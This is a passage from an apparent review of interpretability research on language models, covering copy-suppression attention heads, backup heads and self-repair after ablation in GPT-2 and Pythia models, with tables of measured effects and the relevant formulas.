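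A part can even change from harmful to useful. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested Pythia models on unfinished sentences. In one, Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a drink, so the right answer is "Mary". At step 2,000, Pythia-160M gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in only 32% of cases, although it was getting steadily better at predicting ordinary text. Nine other training runs of the same model also fell below 50%.

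Dahiya and Blondin then replaced the model's vectors at the second "John", in three of its layers, with random vectors of the same length. They measured the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one:

| Point in training | Intact | Vectors replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | −0.75 | +0.17 |
| Step 143,000 (end) | +3.79 | −0.34 |

The same intervention helped the early model but badly damaged the finished one. In the early model, a set of attention heads copied the repeated name towards the output, which made the wrong answer more likely. The head that later uses the second mention to lower that name's score was still almost inactive. When the researchers replaced only this head in the early model with its finished version, the score difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85.

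Dahiya and Blondin don't know why copying develops first. Suppression may not be useful until copying has created a problem, or the order may depend on the training text. They suggest changing how copying develops during training and measuring the effect on suppression.

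## Attention heads that lower the score of the right answer

Some attention heads lower the score of the word a model should predict. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found two of them in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads. The researchers were studying how the model finishes sentences that mention two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". On average, the model scored the right name 3.56 higher than the wrong one, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely.

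Much of this margin comes from three "name mover" heads, which attend to "Mary" and raise its score. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 (the numbers give the layer and the position within it) also attend to "Mary" but lower its score. Anyone who judged them on this task alone would call them defects.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the two heads help the model hedge, because the loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose a model's predictions that an earlier word will come next are right 60% of the time. The table compares two levels of confidence in the repeated word, assuming that when it is wrong, the correct word gets all the remaining probability.

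| Probability given to the repeated word | Loss when it is right | Loss when it is wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.98 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

A head that lowers the probability from 90% to 60% makes the model's predictions worse in most cases but better on average. In the name task, the right answer is always a name that has already appeared, so a head like this can only make the predictions worse.

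### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. They describe its main job in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a word that is already in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. The head attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for other words, such as "war".

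The head's weights fit this description. Let $u_t$ be the unembedding vector of token $t$, and $e_s$ the vector that the model computes for an earlier token $s$ right at the start. If the model is about to predict $t$, the head's attention score for $s$ and its effect on the score of $t$ are roughly

$$u_t^{\top} W_{QK}\, e_s \qquad \text{and} \qquad u_t^{\top} W_{OV}\, e_s$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices, and $W_{OV}$ combines its value and output matrices. Copy suppression requires the first number to be high and the second to be very negative when $s$ and $t$ are the same token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head's attention score was highest for the matching token. For 84.7%, the token the head attended to was among the ten whose scores it lowered most.

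McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains by removing everything else from the head's direct contribution to the output. They kept only its attention to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' own scores. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predicted probabilities, but 45% when measured by the size of the change in loss on each token. A stricter test, which let the head's attention depend only on which tokens the model was predicting, preserved 25%, or 61% after some adjustments. Copy suppression is probably the head's main function, but 76.9% is a generous estimate of its share of the head's behaviour.

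The head is slightly useful on web text, where ablating it raised the average loss by about 0.01, from about 3.03. Half of its benefit came from the 5% of predictions it affected most, and it harmed almost as many predictions as it helped. Most heads in the last three layers make more than a quarter of predictions worse, so lowering the score of the right answer on some texts is poor evidence that a head is defective.

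McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium and, in a weaker form, in Pythia models. They don't know why it develops. It may correct overconfidence or crude copying by earlier layers. It could also offset a side effect of using one matrix for both input and output, but the Pythia models use separate matrices, so that can't be the whole explanation.

The order of events in training is consistent with the suppressing head being a correction for crude copying. In two separately trained GPT-2 models, as in Pythia, Dahiya and Blondin found harmful copying before the head that counters it had matured. At step 1,500, they replaced the first feed-forward block's output with its output for a sentence without the repeated name, and the right name's lead rose by 1.12 in one model and 1.47 in the other. Replacing the head that would later counter the copying changed almost nothing.

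### Direct effects, total effects and self-repair

A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of a token, with everything else in the network held fixed. Its total effect is how much the score changes when someone ablates the head and lets all later parts recompute their outputs. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the right token's score. If ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3:

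$$\text{repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect} = -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$$

Self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for a removed part, can make a working part look nearly useless. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small, and the margin between the two names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight "backup" heads, which Wang and colleagues had identified earlier, had roughly tripled their combined direct effect, from 0.57 to 1.68. Judged by ablation alone, the name movers account for only 11% of the margin, even though they do the most to produce the right name.

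Heads 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the score of the right name, also contribute to the repair. Removing the name movers leaves less copying to suppress, so these two heads subtract less from the score. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the repair by later heads on this task to these two. The backup heads normally attend less to the name because of the name movers' output. Without that output, they attend more to the name and copy it themselves.

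*The Hydra Effect* reports similar behaviour in a model with seven billion parameters, on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a player is known for. After the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the model's top prediction, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, which makes a network learn to work with units missing during training. But this model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

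### Normalisation, and how uneven the repair is

Some repair needs no later head or neuron at all. The model normalises its last hidden state before computing scores. If removing a head shortens that vector, normalisation scales up everything that is left. With $S$ and $S'$ for the vector's length before and after the ablation, the score changes by

$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

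Suppose the score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in length hides more than half of the head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair, though they consider this figure rough. The effect also depends on the type of ablation. On the tokens where one Pythia-160M head mattered most, zeroing it always shortened the final vector, while resampling it did so 91% of the time. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the right token's score, even though the head had been adding to it.

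They also tested individual heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. When they removed a head in a later layer, the model often repaired some of the loss, but rarely all of it, and the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. For some heads, the direct effect on a token hardly predicted the effect of ablating the head.

Part of the repair came from a few neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a score and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the score by only 0.3, because the neuron also stops subtracting. In Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired the most restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, although the layer has 11,008 neurons. Different neurons did this on different texts, so there is no fixed set of neurons to look for.

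### What happens in larger models

Most of the detailed work on self-repair uses GPT-2 small. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ran the name task on six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In each model, they zeroed enough of the heads that retrieve the name to remove a similar direct contribution. They then repeated the ablation while holding the copy-suppression heads and selected backup heads at their normal outputs, so that these heads could not respond to it.

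| Model | Direct contribution removed | Actual drop in the margin | Drop when the other heads cannot respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The negative numbers mean that the three smaller models did slightly better after the damage than before it. The three larger ones lost more than half of what the researchers had removed. Preventing their backup heads from responding makes the damage clearly worse, so those heads do still respond. Gupta and colleagues suggest that changes in other heads may cancel part of the benefit, but they have not tested this.

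Copy suppression also had less influence in the larger models, reducing the right name's lead by about 1.1 at 410 million parameters and 0.2 at 12 billion. In the four smaller models, that lead rose above its final value partway through the layers and then fell back, while in the two largest it was highest at the output. If copy suppression corrects an exaggerated prediction, it should be weaker where there is less exaggeration, as it was here. However, the researchers counted only two suppressing heads in every model, so they may have missed suppression spread over many weaker heads in the large models.

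When Gupta and colleagues quantised the retrieval heads to 4 bits, 55% of the damage reached the output in the smallest model and 91% in the largest. Engineers therefore can't assume that a larger model will tolerate compression because a smaller one does.

Larger models can still look more robust in other experiments. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studies induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it last time. Ablating the five strongest induction heads removed as much as 64% of this ability in one model but only 3.6% in GPT-2 Large. This doesn't contradict the Pythia results, because five heads are a smaller share of a larger model, while Gupta and colleagues matched the amount of damage.

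Some abilities seem to have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for replacements after removing circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. In four models, it found no strong, compact backup circuit, though the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

### Finding parts that repair conceals

Nesse warned that blocking one defence may do no visible harm if the body has others. The natural test is to block several at once. In GPT-2 small, removing the name movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

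Joint ablation requires knowing which parts to remove together. Gong and colleagues measure how much damage ablating each head does to the intact model, then measure it again with the name movers removed. A backup head should matter much more the second time. If you pick one of the eight known backups and one other head at random, this method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the method depends on which heads are missing, not just on the amount of damage.

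The evidence that the ranking works beyond the name task is weaker. In 12 tests on GPT-2 small, covering four kinds of mechanism, the ranking agreed with independently measured repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the heads it selected to an incomplete induction circuit worked better than adding random heads.

Joint ablation can also remove so many heads that the result is hard to interpret. In Pythia-2.8B, the group of heads that *The Communication Map of a Transformer* associates with induction contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. Removing all of them destroyed 97% of the model's induction ability, but removing a control group from the same layers destroyed 90%. Half of the control heads were also in the induction group, because those layers had too few other heads.

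Measuring direct effects avoids the problem of repair, but it misses heads that act through other heads. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of test can matter. They ran GPT-2 small on normal sentences and on versions with three unrelated names, then moved one head's output between the two runs. Putting name mover 9.9's altered output into the normal run lowered the margin by only 0.29, while putting its normal output into the altered run raised the margin by 2.58, the largest increase from any head. But the second test measured almost no effect from the heads that detect the repeated name, because they can't help unless the heads that use their output are also working normally. Researchers who use only one of these tests will overlook important heads.

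The same work shows that whether a head does harm can depend on which other heads are active. Head 10.7 reduced the margin by 1.25 in the intact model but increased it by 0.27 when the name movers were ablated. But three of the supposed backup heads had about the same effect with or without the name movers, so the label "backup" may not suit all eight.

Wider test data is needed to show what copy suppression is for, because its benefit comes from texts in which copying would be a mistake. Ablations on the name task could not have revealed this, whether they removed one head or several together.

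### Is the repair an artefact of ablation?

Apparent repair may be an accident of putting the network in an unfamiliar state. Rushing and Nanda raise this objection to their own findings. They first assumed that later parts of the network were taking over the missing head's work, then discovered that normalisation explained some of the effect. Other cases may have similarly simple explanations.

Normalisation explains only part of the backup heads' increase in importance. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors at their usual values, the known backup heads kept about 80% of that increase and stood out even more clearly from other heads.

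Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make a stronger form of the objection. They argue that nothing switches on after an ablation. Later parts always push against the signal in proportion to its strength, and ablation just takes away what they were pushing against. To test this, they asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers moved these neurons gradually from their normal value ($\lambda = 1$) to their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$), and measured how much each later part $r$ supported the right answer:

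$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

If $\text{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −3, the part contributes −2 in the intact model, +1 at the halfway point and +4 when the signal is fully reversed. Someone who compared only the first and last values would think that a dormant backup had switched on, but a real backup should keep its contribution flat until the signal drops below some level.

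Of 81 later parts, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those pushed against the signal. Straight lines fitted to the results at three settings predicted the results in between fairly well. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, possibly because reversing a signal doesn't necessarily shorten the final vector, while deleting a head often does.

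This is good evidence against the idea of emergency backups, at least for this task. But the researchers chose the 81 parts because their weights favour or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so other parts could behave differently. Even if Ahmad and colleagues are right, the repair is real. The opposing parts work in the intact model too, and they still make whatever an experimenter removes look less important than it is.

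Their account also helps explain why training would produce self-repair. Parts that restrain overconfident predictions, as head 10.7 seems to, would be useful on ordinary text and would produce some repair as a by-product. Protection against missing heads would bring no benefit in normal use, because a network doesn't lose heads then. *The Hydra Effect* speculates that gradient descent may occasionally break parts of a network during training, which would make backups useful then. Training matched models with and without dropout would help decide between these explanations. If repair is a defence against missing parts, it should be stronger in the models trained with dropout, which regularly lose parts during training.
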